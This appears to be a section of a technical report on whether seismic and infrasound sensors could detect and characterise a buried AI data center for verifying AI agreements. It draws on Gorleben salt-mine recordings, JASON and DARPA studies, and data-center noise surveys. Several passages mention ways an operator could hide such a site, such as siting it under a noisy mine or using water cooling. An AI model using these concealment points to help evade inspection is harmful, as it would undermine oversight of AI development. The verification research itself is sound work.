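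For a salt density of 2,200 kg/m³ and the shear-wave speed of 2,590 m/s that Altmann measured, the formula gives the following rms velocities if all three plates push in phase and absorption is ignored.

| Distance | Formula, 60 Hz tone only | Altmann's fit, all frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 2.6 µm/s | 20 µm/s |
| 569 m | 0.46 µm/s | 0.74 µm/s |

The measured values include all vibration from a few hertz to 4.5 kHz, and the pounding produces a lot of vibration above 60 Hz, so they give an upper limit on the tone's strength. At 569 m, the formula could underestimate the tone by a factor of at most 1.6, or about 3 if the plates were out of step. It could also overestimate the tone, since the strength of the tone alone is unknown. Altmann found that readings of the same source at the same distance could differ by a factor of 2 to 5 between positions, which adds uncertainty. Even so,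 the check makes it unlikely that real rock carries a motor's tone much better than is assumed in the running example.

Altmann's later computer models support the same simple approach. *Modelling Seismic Propagation at a Salt Dome* (Altmann, 2014) outlines the project, which simulated waves in three dimensions through the dome and the layers around it. The boundaries between layers did not change the amplitude drastically, according to *Seismic and Accoustic Modeling for Verification* (2016), a summary in a German Physical Society (DPG) conference program. Altmann therefore hoped that formulas for uniform rock would give reasonable estimates. According to the same summary, the force of most sources is unknown, which is also the largest gap for cooling machinery.

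#### What reached the surface

Blasts were 10 to 100 times stronger than the background at the surface, and seismometers in boreholes 5 to 6 km away barely registered them. The grader was the only other source Altmann could detect at the surface. It appeared in the spectrum, but was visible in the recorded waveform only after filtering out everything below 90 Hz. This is consistent with the fitted decay, which gives about 1.7 µm/s at 1.1 km, while the surface background was 1.5 to 3 µm/s even in quiet periods. Heavy rain raised the background to about 15 µm/s at a geophone 0.2 m deep, but only to 3 to 5 µm/s at 7 m.

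The last 300 m to the surface consist of sand, silt and clay. Frequencies up to several hundred hertz passed through this layer, but those above a kilohertz did not. The soil in the earlier absorption table would have reduced a 90 Hz wave by almost 250 dB over the same distance. Deep, compacted sediment evidently transmits vibrations far better than loose surface soil, so a cavern under a few hundred meters of sediment is not necessarily silent.

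#### Engine noise in the walls

The scaler often shook the rock more when it was driving or moving its arm than when it was scraping salt. Altmann attributes this to the engine speeding up at those moments and its sound making the tunnel walls vibrate. Sound from a cooling plant in a cavern would also make the walls vibrate to some extent, even if the machines were mounted on springs.

The effect is probably small for low tones. A 94 dB sound has a pressure of 1 pascal and would push on a 200 m² wall with a force of 200 N, close to that of the example motor. But the screw chillers described earlier produce only about 70 dB in the octave band around 31 Hz, which would push on the same wall with about 13 N. They are much louder around 250 Hz, but there the sound waves are so short that different parts of the wall move in opposite directions and their effects largely cancel. Large fans might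 be a stronger source at low frequencies.

#### Detection ranges

To estimate detection ranges, Altmann assumed that a signal must be at least twice as strong as the background. In a closed mine, with geophones several hundred meters deep, the background might be 0.1 to 0.2 µm/s. The four strongest sources would then be detectable at 1 km. At the quieter end of that range, the scaler and perhaps the large-hole drill would be too. Altmann proposes a ring of buried geophones 1 to 3 km from the repository and considers it virtually certain that the ring would detect drilling and blasting. Whether it would detect a boring machine needed further study.

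This test uses only the total strength of the vibration, and the example motor would fail it. At 569 m in salt, the motor would produce a peak velocity of about 0.4 nm/s, while the quietest tunnel wall in Altmann's comparison vibrated at 80 nm/s rms. Searching for a narrow spectral line is much more sensitive. By the earlier formula for recording time, detecting a perfectly steady tone would take about 3 minutes of recording if the noise is spread evenly up to 4.5 kHz, or 2 hours if all of it lies below 100 Hz. Altmann notes that spectra can reveal signals hidden in the noise but does not calculate ranges for them.

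Horst Kühnicke of the Fraunhofer Institute in Dresden made separate recordings at Gorleben, between 30 and 160 kHz. DPG's *Monitoring und Überwachung von Kernmaterialien* summarizes the results. Kühnicke located continuous working noise to within 10 m from a distance of 300 m, and estimated that gentle excavation methods would be detectable up to 500 m away. Nothing could be detected at these frequencies from the surface.

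This is a rare published figure for how well sensors can locate a continuous source in rock, but it does not apply to motors. In this salt, a shear wave is about 9 cm long at 30 kHz and 86 m long at 30 Hz, so ten meters is more than a hundred wavelengths at the higher frequency but only an eighth of a wavelength at the lower one.

### Fans, pumps and generators that run all day

Ventilation appeared in the Gorleben data as background noise that interfered with detection. During the grader test, the background in the tunnels ranged from 0.08 to 1.2 µm/s rms, and Altmann suspects that ventilators and other machines at various distances caused the differences. The grader could be detected at up to about 1 km where the background was low, but only up to 500 m or 200 m where it was higher.

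The higher figure is much more than the example motor would produce at any distance beyond a few meters. Real mine machinery may therefore shake rock harder than an imbalance force of 240 N would, but the evidence is weak because Altmann did not switch the fans off one by one or give their distances. At one position, the wall velocity swung between a few µm/s and nearly 100 µm/s within seconds. Altmann could not explain these swings, which two sensors 20 to 30 m away did not record.

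The study of the Sanford underground physics laboratory discussed earlier attributed wandering spectral lines near 5 and 10 Hz to ventilation. A large fan turning 300 times a minute would produce a 5 Hz tone with a harmonic at 10 Hz, but the study doesn't give enough detail to confirm that mechanism. The sensors were in the same mine as the fans, so the recordings show that ventilation makes recognizable tones in rock, but not that the tones reach the surface.

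Sanford would be a good place to find out. Mandic (2018) describes an array that ran there for two years with 15 stations underground and 9 on the surface, their positions accurate to about a meter. An analyst who knew when a fan was running could follow its tone from level to level. At KAGRA, the Japanese underground detector, the surface comparison mentioned earlier covers only the overall vibration and does not isolate the vibration from the laboratory's own pumps and air conditioning.

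The JASON report describes the recording closest to one of a data center's power supply. Engineers from Litton Systems, a defense company, used a laser to measure the vibration of an above-ground exhaust stack that served underground electric generators. The signal between 10 and 100 Hz exceeded the roughly 1 µm/s of noise they expected from a laser sensor. Happer and colleagues note that a well-hidden site may not have such a stack. The vibration also reached the measurement point through a metal pipe in the open air, not through rock.

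No published test appears to have recorded an underground data center, but such a test would not be difficult. The Iron Mountain site at Boyers is in a Pennsylvania limestone mine, much like Pleasant Gap, and a similar array on the ground above it could record for a few weeks. If the operator switched from one pump to its spare at known times, as the Oak Ridge operators did with their fans, analysts could match each tone to a machine. An ordinary geophone 200 m from the example motor in hard rock would need less than two minutes of recording to detect its tone, according to the earlier formulas. Failure to find it under such easy conditions would be strong evidence against detection at 1 km.

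### JASON's verdict and the Korean tunnels

JASON considered ten ways of finding out what is inside an underground site whose location is already suspected. It rated five of them promising: vibration sensing, aerial and satellite images, measurements on power lines, spectroscopy, and chemical or biological sensors. Vibration sensing was supposed to reveal the presence and location of machines within the 1 km range mentioned earlier.

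The rating was advice on where to spend research money. Happer and colleagues describe no recording of a pump or fan at 1 km, and they expected the fans, elevators and machine tools of a finished site to give much smaller signals than the boring machine 50 m down. They thought vibration sensing was particularly valuable during construction, when following the boring machine would reveal the tunnel layout. In 1999, locating machinery to within 10 m with arrays of standard geophones was still their goal.

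Some of their practical problems are now easier to solve. They wanted to drop geophones from aircraft on spikes that would stick in the ground, and needed to know each position to within half a wavelength. GPS receivers at the time used a fair amount of power and were only marginally accurate enough. Half a wavelength at 30 Hz in hard rock is 50 m, and any phone can now fix its position to within that distance. Weak vibrations from the machines and background noise in the ground are still problems.

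The report also draws on the search for tunnels under the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea, which began in 1974. Hundreds of people used aerial photographs, seismic listening, electromagnetic soundings between boreholes, and a fleet of drilling rigs. They had found four tunnels by 1990, while defectors said North Korea had completed about a dozen by the 1970s.

Happer and colleagues attribute the four tunnel discoveries mainly to defectors, along with North Korean mistakes and some luck. Drilling and geophysical instruments were mostly used to locate tunnels that defectors had already described. North Korea also masked the seismic signals of its blasting by holding artillery practice nearby.

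The comparison partly understates how useful sensors would be for finding data centers, which make noise while they operate, unlike finished tunnels. Artillery fire would not hide a pump well, since an analyst can delete the noisy moments and keep the rest of the recording. An operator would hide the site better by placing it under a mine or waterworks that has its own pumps. But as in Korea, someone would probably have to identify the mountain first, and sensors could then help check it. Happer and colleagues report that nearly every study of the subject repeats the phrase "no silver bullets".

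### DARPA's ground sensors

DARPA, which had commissioned the JASON study, went on to develop its own system. DARPA's *Counter Underground Facilities (CUGF) Unattended Ground Sensor System and Innovative Technology Initiatives* (2002) asked companies for a working prototype that would monitor and locate the power and ventilation systems of underground sites. Military planners were interested in ventilation shafts and power supplies because they are vulnerable points, and they also wanted to know after an attack whether a site had stopped working.

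The prototype was to combine passive acoustic, seismic and electromagnetic sensors that people would place by hand. DARPA specified sensors sensitive enough that background noise, rather than their own electronics, would limit what they could detect. It expected to fund two teams and classify their proposals as secret.

In a 2004 talk, Duckworth said DARPA had "proven that signals from underground facilities can be exploited" to provide key information about their function and level of activity. Duckworth also said that the sensors had reached the intended sensitivity, and announced a demonstration for later that year at stand-in facilities in two challenging environments.

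The talk does not give the distance from the sensors to the machines, the depth of the machines, which signals came through the ground, or how often the system was wrong. DARPA did not release those figures. Duckworth had access to the data and may well be right, but the system combined three types of sensor, so an outsider cannot tell whether the seismic part worked by itself. The result could have come from a geophone at 500 m or from a magnetic sensor beside a power cable.

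To find unknown sites quickly, DARPA next turned to a low-flying drone that would carry mainly electric and magnetic sensors. This suggests that it saw the limits of geophones in the ground, which cannot search a large area as an aircraft can.

Duckworth also qualified the claim about function, saying near the end of the talk that "we really need to address the classification problem" and asking how to tell a hospital from a hostile bunker when both run on emergency power. Duckworth suggested comparing several kinds of measurement. By 2004, then, DARPA was confident that it could detect an underground generator but was still looking for a way to determine what the generator was powering.

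## Sound in the air from vents, fans and cooling towers

DARPA's system for underground sites monitored sound in the air as well as vibrations in the ground. A hall full of pumps and fans is loud, but almost none of that sound can leave through the rock. The share of sound energy that crosses from one material into another depends on the product of density and sound speed in each. This product is about 410 kg per square meter per second for air and about 14 million for hard rock, so only about 0.01% of the energy crosses (4 × 410 / 14,000,000). Sound from a cavern has to cross twice, into the rock and out into the air above, which leaves about one part in 70 million.

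The vibrating hillside produces very little sound in the air. In the running example, the ground at 1 km moves at 0.2 nm/s, which creates a pressure of 8 × 10⁻⁸ pascals (Pa), thousands of times below the noise of a good infrasound sensor. Airborne detection therefore depends on sound from outdoor cooling equipment and from openings such as ventilation shafts, tunnel portals and generator exhausts.

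### A ventilated tunnel complex in Nevada

At least one underground complex is audible from outside. *Cyclic Background Noise Variations on Infrasound Microbarometers From Micrometeorology and Human Activity*, by Malach, Bowman and colleagues, analyzes a month of recordings from the Nevada National Security Site, a restricted area 60 km from the nearest town. Two of the three stations stood a few hundred meters from a tunnel complex whose ventilation runs day and night from Monday to Thursday and stops for the weekend.

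At both stations, sound above about 20 Hz was stronger on workdays than on weekends, even at night, when nobody occupies the complex. Malach and colleagues attribute this to the ventilation, which people can hear hundreds of meters from the entrance. The third station, beside an access road, recorded extra sound only during the day on workdays, which is consistent with traffic noise.

Nobody tested this by switching the fans on and off, but the weekly schedule is hard to explain any other way. A data center runs all week, so its fans would not show this pattern. All three stations also recorded continuous lines at 30, 60 and 120 Hz. These may come from transformers and power lines, or from electrical interference in the sensor cables, so a 30 Hz line near a suspected site would not prove that a motor is there.

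### Low tones from small openings

If the airflow through a small opening in the ground pulses by U cubic meters per second at frequency f, the pressure at distance r is

p = ρ f U / r,

where ρ is the density of air. At half the frequency, the same pulse of air makes half the pressure, a loss of 6 dB. Stubbs, Brenner and colleagues (2005), in *Tactical Infrasound*, a later JASON report, apply the same rule to vehicles. A vehicle 10 m long radiates poorly below about 33 Hz, where the wavelength is longer than the vehicle. For an 8 m cooling-tower fan the limit is about 43 Hz, so its blade-pass tone at 16 Hz loses 8 or 9 dB.

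A fan in the open also radiates long-wavelength sound poorly, because it pushes air forward while drawing air in from behind, and the pressures from its two sides nearly cancel. A ventilation shaft prevents this cancellation if the air enters the site somewhere else, because only one side of the fan faces the opening.

A shaft can also strengthen particular tones. At low frequencies, most of the sound that reaches the open end reflects back down. An opening 2 m wide lets out about 2% of the power at 5 Hz, 15% at 16 Hz and 40% at 30 Hz. The reflected sound builds up at resonant frequencies, which depend on the length of the shaft. With a fan at the bottom of a 20 m shaft, these are near 4, 13, 21 and 30 Hz. At 30 Hz, the pulses of air leaving the shaft could be up to seven times stronger than without it, though friction along the walls reduces this. In a 200 m shaft, the resonant frequencies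 are less than 1 Hz apart, so any tone is close to one of them.

### Paths through the air

Without wind or temperature differences, sound pressure falls as 1/r, or 20 dB for every tenfold increase in distance. Air absorbs very little at low frequencies, roughly 0.4 dB per kilometer at 125 Hz and much less at 30 Hz, while the hard rock of the running example absorbs 11 dB per kilometer at 120 Hz. A tone that escapes into the air is therefore much more likely to travel far than one in the ground, but its path depends on the weather.

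Sound bends toward air where it travels more slowly. Its effective speed is the speed in still air, which rises with temperature, plus the speed of any wind blowing toward the listener. On a sunny day the air is warmest near the ground, so sound bends upward and leaves a shadow zone. If the temperature falls by 1 °C every 100 m of height, the shadow for a sensor at a height of 1 m begins about 1 km from a vent 5 m high. The shadow begins closer to the vent if the sensor is upwind.

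On a clear night the ground cools and the lowest air becomes the coldest. Sound then bends down and stays in a layer, or duct, a few hundred meters deep. The same happens to sound traveling downwind. *Low frequency noise from large wind turbines* reports that, beyond a certain distance downwind, sound at 8 to 16 Hz lost only 3 dB with each doubling of distance instead of 6.

Higher ducts matter at longer range. According to Stubbs and colleagues, sound in a windless atmosphere returns to the ground only from an altitude of about 110 km, and lands at least 200 km away. This path weakens sound tenfold at 2 Hz and far more at higher frequencies. A favorable wind at an altitude of about 50 km creates a lower duct, where the loss stays below tenfold up to about 100 Hz. Dutch sensors have also recorded explosions inside shadow zones, at distances of 3 to 70 km, probably because turbulence scattered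 the sound into them or the sound bent around their edges.

Hills also change how much sound reaches a given place. Buxton (2026), in *FDTD Model of Noise Pollution from an AI Data Center*, simulated a 100 Hz sound traveling up to 2.5 km from a data center under construction beside the Ohio River in Pennsylvania. Slopes facing the site received more sound than 1/r spreading predicts, while places behind the first ridge received far less. Temperature changed the level by only 2 or 3 dB, but the model had no wind, and its steepest temperature gradient was 12 °C per kilometer. The gradient just above the ground can be ten times steeper on a clear night. The terrain result is more reliable, and it matters for a site inside a mountain, where a vent may open into a narrow valley.

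### Wind noise, hoses and arrays

Wind is the main source of noise for infrasound sensors. Turbulent eddies change the air pressure as they drift past, but these changes are not sound waves. Stubbs and colleagues derive how the noise depends on frequency. In ordinary turbulence, the speed v of an eddy grows as the cube root of its size, and the eddy turns over at a frequency f of roughly v divided by its size, so v² is proportional to 1/f. Pressure is proportional to v², so the noise power per hertz falls as 1/f³, or 30 dB for every tenfold increase in frequency. The noise power also grows at least as the fourth power of the wind speed.

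A porous hose reduces wind noise by averaging the pressure along its length. Pressure changes from eddies a few meters apart are unrelated, so they partly cancel, while a long sound wave has nearly the same pressure everywhere along the hose. The method fails once the hoses extend over a large part of a wavelength. Stubbs and colleagues examined Army arrays near the Korean demilitarized zone that averaged pressure over about 12 m. A circular filter of that width completely cancels sound traveling horizontally at 34 Hz, close to the rotation tone of a four-pole motor. Detecting cooling machinery would require smaller filters. Malach and colleagues instead used perforated domes, which reduce wind noise by up to 7 dB between 0.1 and 20 Hz.

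An analyst can also use an array to find the direction a sound comes from, as with seismic waves. The site and hour of recording also matter. In Nevada, wind noise was lowest around sunset and shortly after sunrise, and one station was noisiest at night while another only 600 m away was noisiest by day.

### JASON's case for frequencies up to 100 Hz

The US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center asked JASON how to make better use of infrasound monitoring. Stations that monitor for nuclear tests thousands of kilometers away use frequencies below a few hertz, and battlefield microphones mostly work above 100 Hz. In JASON's response, Stubbs and colleagues recommended using the frequencies in between for distances up to 100 km, because most of the sources they considered are stronger at tens of hertz than at a few hertz, wind noise is weaker there, and the lower atmospheric ducts still carry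 the sound.

The report focuses on trucks, tanks, helicopters, drones, artillery and missile launches as sources. The only steady sources it discusses are bridges and other large structures. In the 1970s, a detector in New York State regularly picked up an 8.5 Hz signal from the Tappan Zee Bridge, more than 8 km away. The report lists underground facilities among the targets of the Army's stations but gives no spectrum or detection range for one.

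The report's worked example is a tank with a 90 dB engine tone at 25 Hz, which would be detectable about 35 km away against a background of 16 dB. This range looks optimistic. With simple 1/r spreading, a tone of 90 dB at 1 m (relative to 20 millionths of a pascal, the reference for sound in air) falls to 16 dB after 5 km. To be detectable at 35 km, it would have to be 90 dB at 7 m, and the report does not state the distance for its 90 dB figure. The background is also very low. The report's own figure for sensor noise, 3 × 10⁻⁷ Pa² per hertz, equals 29 dB in a 1 Hz band and falls to 16 dB only in a band about 0.05 Hz wide.

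### The range of a cooling-tower fan

Bray and Dominici (2026), in *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers*, give a rule from older cooling-tower studies for the total sound power of a tower with propeller fans:

L = 95 + 10 log₁₀(fan horsepower),

in decibels relative to a trillionth of a watt. A 50-horsepower fan (37 kW) radiates 112 dB, or about 0.16 watts. Suppose that a tenth of this power is in a blade-pass tone at 60 Hz. If the sound spreads evenly over a hemisphere, the level of the tone at a distance of r meters is 94 − 20 log₁₀ r, which is 54 dB at 100 m and 34 dB at 1 km.

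In nearly calm air, a reasonable estimate of wind noise at 1 Hz is 60 dB in a band 1 Hz wide, similar to levels that infrasound arrays have recorded on quiet nights in New Mexico. By the 1/f³ rule, wind noise at 60 Hz is 7 dB, so the sensor's own noise of 29 dB limits detection. A wind 5.6 times as fast raises the wind noise by 30 dB. The table gives the distance at which the tone falls to the noise level.

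| Air | Noise at 60 Hz in a 1 Hz band | Distance, 1 Hz band | Distance, 0.01 Hz band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly calm | 29 dB | 1.8 km | 15 km |
| Windy | 37 dB | 0.7 km | 6 km |

In the windy case, a 16 Hz tone of the same power would fall below the noise at 1 km, even in the narrow band. This supports JASON's preference for higher frequencies.

The narrower band works only if the fan keeps its speed for 100 seconds. Requiring the tenfold margin in power used earlier would reduce the distances to about a third, and a shadow zone that weakens the sound by another 20 dB would reduce them to a tenth. The calculation also leaves out traffic and other machines, which are often louder than wind noise at 60 Hz. A few kilometers on a quiet night is a fair estimate for one fan. At Oak Ridge, a phone picked up the cooling-tower fans at 914 m.

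### A wind farm at 90 km

Infrasound can travel much farther from a large source. Marcillo, Arrowsmith and colleagues placed four arrays 13, 54, 90 and 126 km from a New Mexico wind farm with 60 turbines of 1.6 MW each (*On infrasound generated by wind farms and its propagation*). They searched 28 days of recordings for a tone at 0.879 Hz, the rate at which the blades passed the towers.

Arrays detected the wind farm 9.4% of the time at 13 km, 3.1% at 54 km and 0.9% at 90 km, mostly at night. Weather balloons showed atmospheric ducts between 200 and about 1,500 m deep on many of those nights. The farthest array did not detect the wind farm, perhaps because a mountain range disrupted the duct.

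The directions of the detected sound are much better evidence than the percentages. At all three arrays, the most common direction was within 2° of the wind farm. The percentages alone would not be convincing, because the test counted a tone as detected when it exceeded the background by two standard deviations, which random noise would do about 2% of the time.

For a buried site, the low percentages matter as much as the 90 km. An inspector who recorded for a single night could easily have found nothing, even 13 km from 60 turbines with rotors 82 m across. Lab Manager's *Mapping the Industrial 'Hum' in the U.S* (2019) reports that such recordings of wind farms prompted Marcillo's group to look for the same tones in the ground, which led to the American map described earlier.

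### The Windsor Hum

In 2011, residents of Windsor, Ontario, began complaining of a low hum that came and went. A seismic study by the Canadian government found a tone near 35 Hz that had traveled through the air rather than the ground. The most probable source was Zug Island, an industrial island on the American side of the Detroit River. Global Affairs Canada's *Summary of the Windsor Hum Study Results* presents conflicting findings from two follow-up studies in 2013.

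The University of Windsor concluded that the blast furnaces on Zug Island were the likely source of the hum. It had no direct proof, because the hum occurred on only a few days and never when the team had its sound-locating equipment on the river. Western University ran two infrasound arrays for about a month but could not find a common signal to locate the source. One array recorded 30 and 35 Hz tones when residents reported the hum, but their direction pointed well south of Zug Island.

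SooToday's *Infamous Windsor Hum finally dies down* reports that U.S. Steel had announced cutbacks at its Zug Island plant from April 1, 2020. According to NPR, the complaints stopped once the blast furnaces shut down, and Colin Novak, who led the University of Windsor study, was 99% sure that the mystery was solved. Zug Island is still the best explanation, but some doubt remains because the evidence is an absence of complaints rather than a measurement, and the pandemic was quieting other industry in the same weeks. Although the source was loud enough to disturb a city, a month of recording with two arrays did not locate it.

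### Recordings beside data centers

Bray and Dominici searched for sound measurements at large data centers up to July 2026 and found no peer-reviewed study that used calibrated instruments and published spectra. The best they found was a consultant's survey of a Microsoft site in Australia, which reports 56 dB(A) at 2 m from the transformers and 59 dB(A) at an air-handling unit's outside louver. The "(A)" means the levels are weighted to approximate human hearing, which largely discounts low frequencies.

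In the available spectra, the tones are mostly between 70 and 140 Hz. At a site in North Dakota, consultants found a 118 Hz tone in the soundtrack of a news broadcast and inferred that it came from a six-bladed fan turning 1,180 times a minute. That is a plausible motor speed, but nobody checked the fan. Noisy sites are also overrepresented in the record, because most sites came to attention through complaints.

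The most useful low-frequency data come from Prince William County, Virginia, which hired the acoustician David Nelson. His *Site Visit Data and Observations* (2025) reports a slowly pulsating tone near 30 Hz in a quiet residential area. Two identical machines running at slightly different speeds would produce such a pulse, and the frequency would fit four-pole motors. Nelson thought the most likely source was a site with cooling towers a mile (1.6 km) to the north.

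The attribution is doubtful. Nelson described the tone as just below the threshold of hearing, which is about 60 dB at 30 Hz. Unless a duct channeled the sound, a source a mile away would have to emit about 16 watts in that one tone, a hundred times the total sound power of the 50-horsepower fan.

Nelson then monitored homes beside an Amazon data center for several days. *Great Oaks Sound Monitoring* (Nelson, 2025) reports a 55 Hz tone of about 51 dB at every location and at all times. The example fan would produce this level at about 140 m, so the level is plausible for cooling equipment, but Nelson did not trace the tone to a machine. A much stronger 90 Hz tone appeared early on weekday mornings. Nelson had listed a 90 Hz tone with the data center's noise in February, but by May had learned that it came from a train yard.

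Most of the remaining sound was traffic. In *Bonneville Ln Sound Monitoring*, Nelson (2025) compared the neighborhood with one that had no data center nearby and found broadly similar spectra, with a peak from engines around 63 Hz and another from tires around 1,000 Hz. The engine peak is in the same range as many fan tones. In *Isolating Source Contributions*, Nelson (2025) tried to subtract the traffic sound by measuring it behind houses that blocked the data center's sound. At one site, the two measurements differed by less than 3 dB in every band, which is too little for a valid subtraction.

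Most of these measurements were of sound level in wide frequency bands, made to enforce a noise ordinance, and a search for narrow spectral lines would be more sensitive. Still, Nelson could not separate the data center's noise from traffic with a single measurement, even knowing where the data center was.

*Data centers face increasing infrasound complaints from neighboring communities* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports residents' claims of headaches, insomnia and nausea. *Contra Benn Jordan* (Masley, 2026) disputes the popular videos behind some of the alarm. *AI Data Centers & Low Frequency Noise*, from the sensor vendor QuakeLogic, asserts that the hum "travels miles" through the air. None of these sources establishes a detection range.

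### A site cooled by water

An operator can make outdoor fans quieter. Bray and Dominici cite a reduction of about 10 dB(A) after Amazon refitted the fans at its Virginia site, for an estimated $30 million. A site next to cold water can avoid large outdoor fans, as the Lefdal mine does by using its fjord for cooling.

A buried facility that generates its own power still needs an air intake and an exhaust for its engines or turbines. The Acoustical Society of America's *Helping Noisy Data Centers Fit Into Residential Neighborhoods* quotes an acoustician who says that on-site power generation is often at least as noisy as the data center it serves.

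If the grid supplies the power, the remaining airflow is mainly fresh air for the staff. Twenty people need about 0.2 cubic meters a second, thousands of times less than air cooling needs, and a half-horsepower fan is ample. It would radiate 20 dB less than the 50-horsepower fan according to the cooling-tower rule, though that rule was not meant for such small fans. In calm air, its tone would fall below the sensor's noise in a 1 Hz band at about 200 m. The operator could shorten that distance by putting the fan deep inside the tunnel behind a silencer.

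## What a detected tone would show about a facility

Suppose geophones around a hill record a steady tone near 30 Hz. An analyst could use it to support four claims, each needing more evidence than the one before it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A machine is running | A line well above the noise on several sensors, with electrical pickup ruled out |
| The machine is inside this hill | Sensors on several sides that agree on one position, and no machine on the surface there |
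| It belongs to a large cooling plant | Many similar machines that run all the time, plus signs of high power use and waste heat |
| The plant serves AI computing | A pattern that only AI work produces, or evidence from records, informants or an inspection |

### Locating a source without arrival times

Seismologists cannot use arrival times to locate a steadily running pump, as they do for an earthquake, because each cycle of its tone looks like the one before. According to Geospace, a maker of seismic instruments, seismic monitoring developed around the short pulses of earthquakes and nuclear tests, while undersea monitoring also covers continuous tones.

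Waiting for a pump to start or stop gives little help in locating it, because a large motor takes seconds to change speed and a shear wave in hard rock travels 3 km in one second. The check valve, which keeps water from running back through a stopped pump, makes a sharper signal. *Detection of Buried Machinery in Underground Tunnels Using Three-Dimensional Seismic Gradiometry* (Hoots, Jensen and colleagues, 2019) simulated a 4-inch valve slamming shut in a tunnel 100 m deep, with a force of 8,000 newtons (N) over about 20 milliseconds. Three groups of ten sensors, each about 8 m across, were enough to locate the valve. In the hard rock of the running example, such a pulse would move the ground at roughly 7 nm/s at 1 km, which is below an ordinary geophone's own noise of about 23 nm/s over a 50 Hz band. A longer recording does not help with a single pulse.

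An analyst can use a tone's amplitude, direction and phase to locate its source. If amplitude falls as 1/r, a sensor that records twice the amplitude of another is half as far from the source. Each such ratio places the source on a circle, and the circles from a few sensors cross at one point. This method roughly located a pump at Oak Ridge about 15 m from the nearest sensor, but at 1 km local geology can affect amplitude more than the differences in distance do.

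Direction comes from a small array. When a wave crosses two sensors a distance d apart, their recordings differ in phase by

Δφ = 2π f d cos θ / v,

where θ is the angle between the wave's path and the line joining the sensors. The sensors should stand less than half a wavelength apart (50 m at 30 Hz in hard rock), or several directions will fit the same phase difference. Directions from two arrays cross at the source. In the simulation by Hoots and colleagues, the directions had an uncertainty of about 6°, which is 100 m to either side at a distance of 1 km. A tone is harder than their pulse. The direct wave of a pulse arrives before its echoes, so an analyst can discard the echoes, whereas the echoes of a tone overlap with the direct wave all the time and distort its apparent direction.

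An analyst can also compare phases across the whole network at once. The method, matched-field processing, comes from ocean acoustics. The analyst divides the ground into trial positions, calculates the distance r_k from each position to every sensor k, and computes a score from the measured phases φ_k:

S = | (1/N) Σ exp(i(φ_k + 2π f r_k / v)) |.

S is close to 1 at the right position, where the N terms line up, and about 1/√N at a wrong one, where they mostly cancel. *Noise source localization using Matched Field Processing* (Umlauft, Flores Estrella and colleagues, 2017) tested the method on continuous sources. With 30 sensors in an area 50 m across, the method correctly located the wind turbine in the middle. With five stations in a circle 1.5 km wide, it located a geyser in Java and traced its feeding channel to a depth of 100 m.

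The geyser result is encouraging because the sensor spacing is realistic for a suspected site. But boiling water makes noise at many frequencies, while a motor makes it at only a few. With a single frequency, candidate source positions a whole wavelength apart can fit the data almost equally well. The method also needs an accurate wave speed. If one sensor is 1 km farther from the source than another, the difference is ten wavelengths at 30 Hz, so a 5% error in the speed shifts the calculated phase difference by half a cycle, enough to turn a match into a mismatch.

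Claassen, in *The Feasibility of Monitoring Continuous Wave Sources with Seismic Arrays*, explains that uneven rock scrambles the phase between distant sensors. This limits how large an array can usefully be, and therefore how well it can separate one machine from another. *Applying Seismic Methods to National Security Problems*, a report from a US national laboratory, also finds that existing tracking systems do not model unknown geology adequately.

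Happer and colleagues expected a resolution of about one wavelength, with some chance of doing better by comparing phases. For a 30 Hz tone in hard rock, that is about 100 m, which is fine enough to identify the hill the machine is in but too coarse to show whether it is in a cavern or in a pumping station beside the cavern's entrance.

### Cooling plants and similar sites

A buried data center should contain many similar machines, run them continuously, and draw a lot of electricity. An analyst can check the number of machines to some extent. Ten four-pole motors whose tones spread over 0.15 Hz are about 0.015 Hz apart, and a recording of a minute or two can separate them if their speeds stay constant. With a hundred motors, the gaps shrink to 0.0015 Hz, and a 1% change in voltage moves each tone by several times that. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam,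 2026) reports that cooling increasingly runs on variable-speed drives, so the pattern may also look quite different.

Machinery that runs constantly is easy to observe but common. The table lists expectations based on how each kind of site works, not on comparative recordings.

| Site | What it shares with a data center | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | Fans and drainage pumps that run day and night | Blasts, vehicles, shift changes |
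| Waterworks | Several large, similar pumps | Flow that follows water demand through the day |
| Metro station | Fans, pumps, transformers | Trains, and often a pause at night |
| Factory | Motors, compressors, chillers | Shifts, weekends, hammering or pressing |
| Military bunker | Ventilation, cooling, generators | A smaller load, or nothing |
| Cryptocurrency mine or ordinary data center | Nearly everything | The computing work itself |

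The signals that help distinguish one buried facility from another come mostly from sources other than cooling and electrical machinery, such as trains or blasting. A data center has few distinctive sounds, so an analyst would have to identify it largely by the absence of such signals. That is weak evidence, because a sensor can fail to detect a train or blast that did occur.

Electrical load best distinguishes a large data center from a small bunker, but vibration is a poor measure of it. The force a rotor exerts depends on its balance as much as its mass. A 78 kg rotor at balance grade G16 exerts the same 240 N as the running example's 500 kg rotor at G2.5. A strong tone could therefore come from a single poorly balanced fan.

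Other instruments measure the load better. Happer and colleagues describe small sensors that could record a power line's current from nearby, and waveform distortions that indicate rectifiers and other switching equipment. A site's warm-water discharge is another clue. Together, the tone, the current and the warm water would make a good case for a large cooling plant.

### Duckworth's hospital and bunker

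Duckworth raised this difficulty in a 2004 talk, using the example of a hospital and a hostile bunker that both run on emergency power. The talk's second example was a shepherd's cave and a terrorist hideout whose occupants both listen to the BBC on power from a Honda generator.

Two generators of the same model sound alike whatever they power, because a generator's tones depend on its engine, cylinders and speed. Better sensors alone therefore do not show what a facility is for. Only the load over time might differ. Some generator sets slow by a few percent between no load and full load, so the frequency of the tone roughly indicates the load. A hospital's load should rise in the morning, while a data center's should stay nearly flat. But a waterworks, a cold store or a bunker can also have a flat load, and many modern generators hold the same speed at any load.

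Comparing several types of measurement, as Duckworth suggested, takes analysts and communications capacity, both of which were scarce according to the talk. For AI agreements, it is even harder to tell a facility's purpose from its machinery, because a site that trains AI models and one that stores bank records may use the same pumps, transformers and chillers and differ only in what their chips do.

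### Power swings during AI training

Training an AI model draws power in an unusual pattern. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, explains that the chips in a large training job work in lockstep. In each training step, they calculate at nearly full power, then drop to nearly idle power while they exchange results. In a large cluster, these swings amount to tens or hundreds of megawatts. Most of their energy was between 0.2 and 3 Hz in the job the engineers measured. Ordinary data center work is not synchronized in this way, according to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*.

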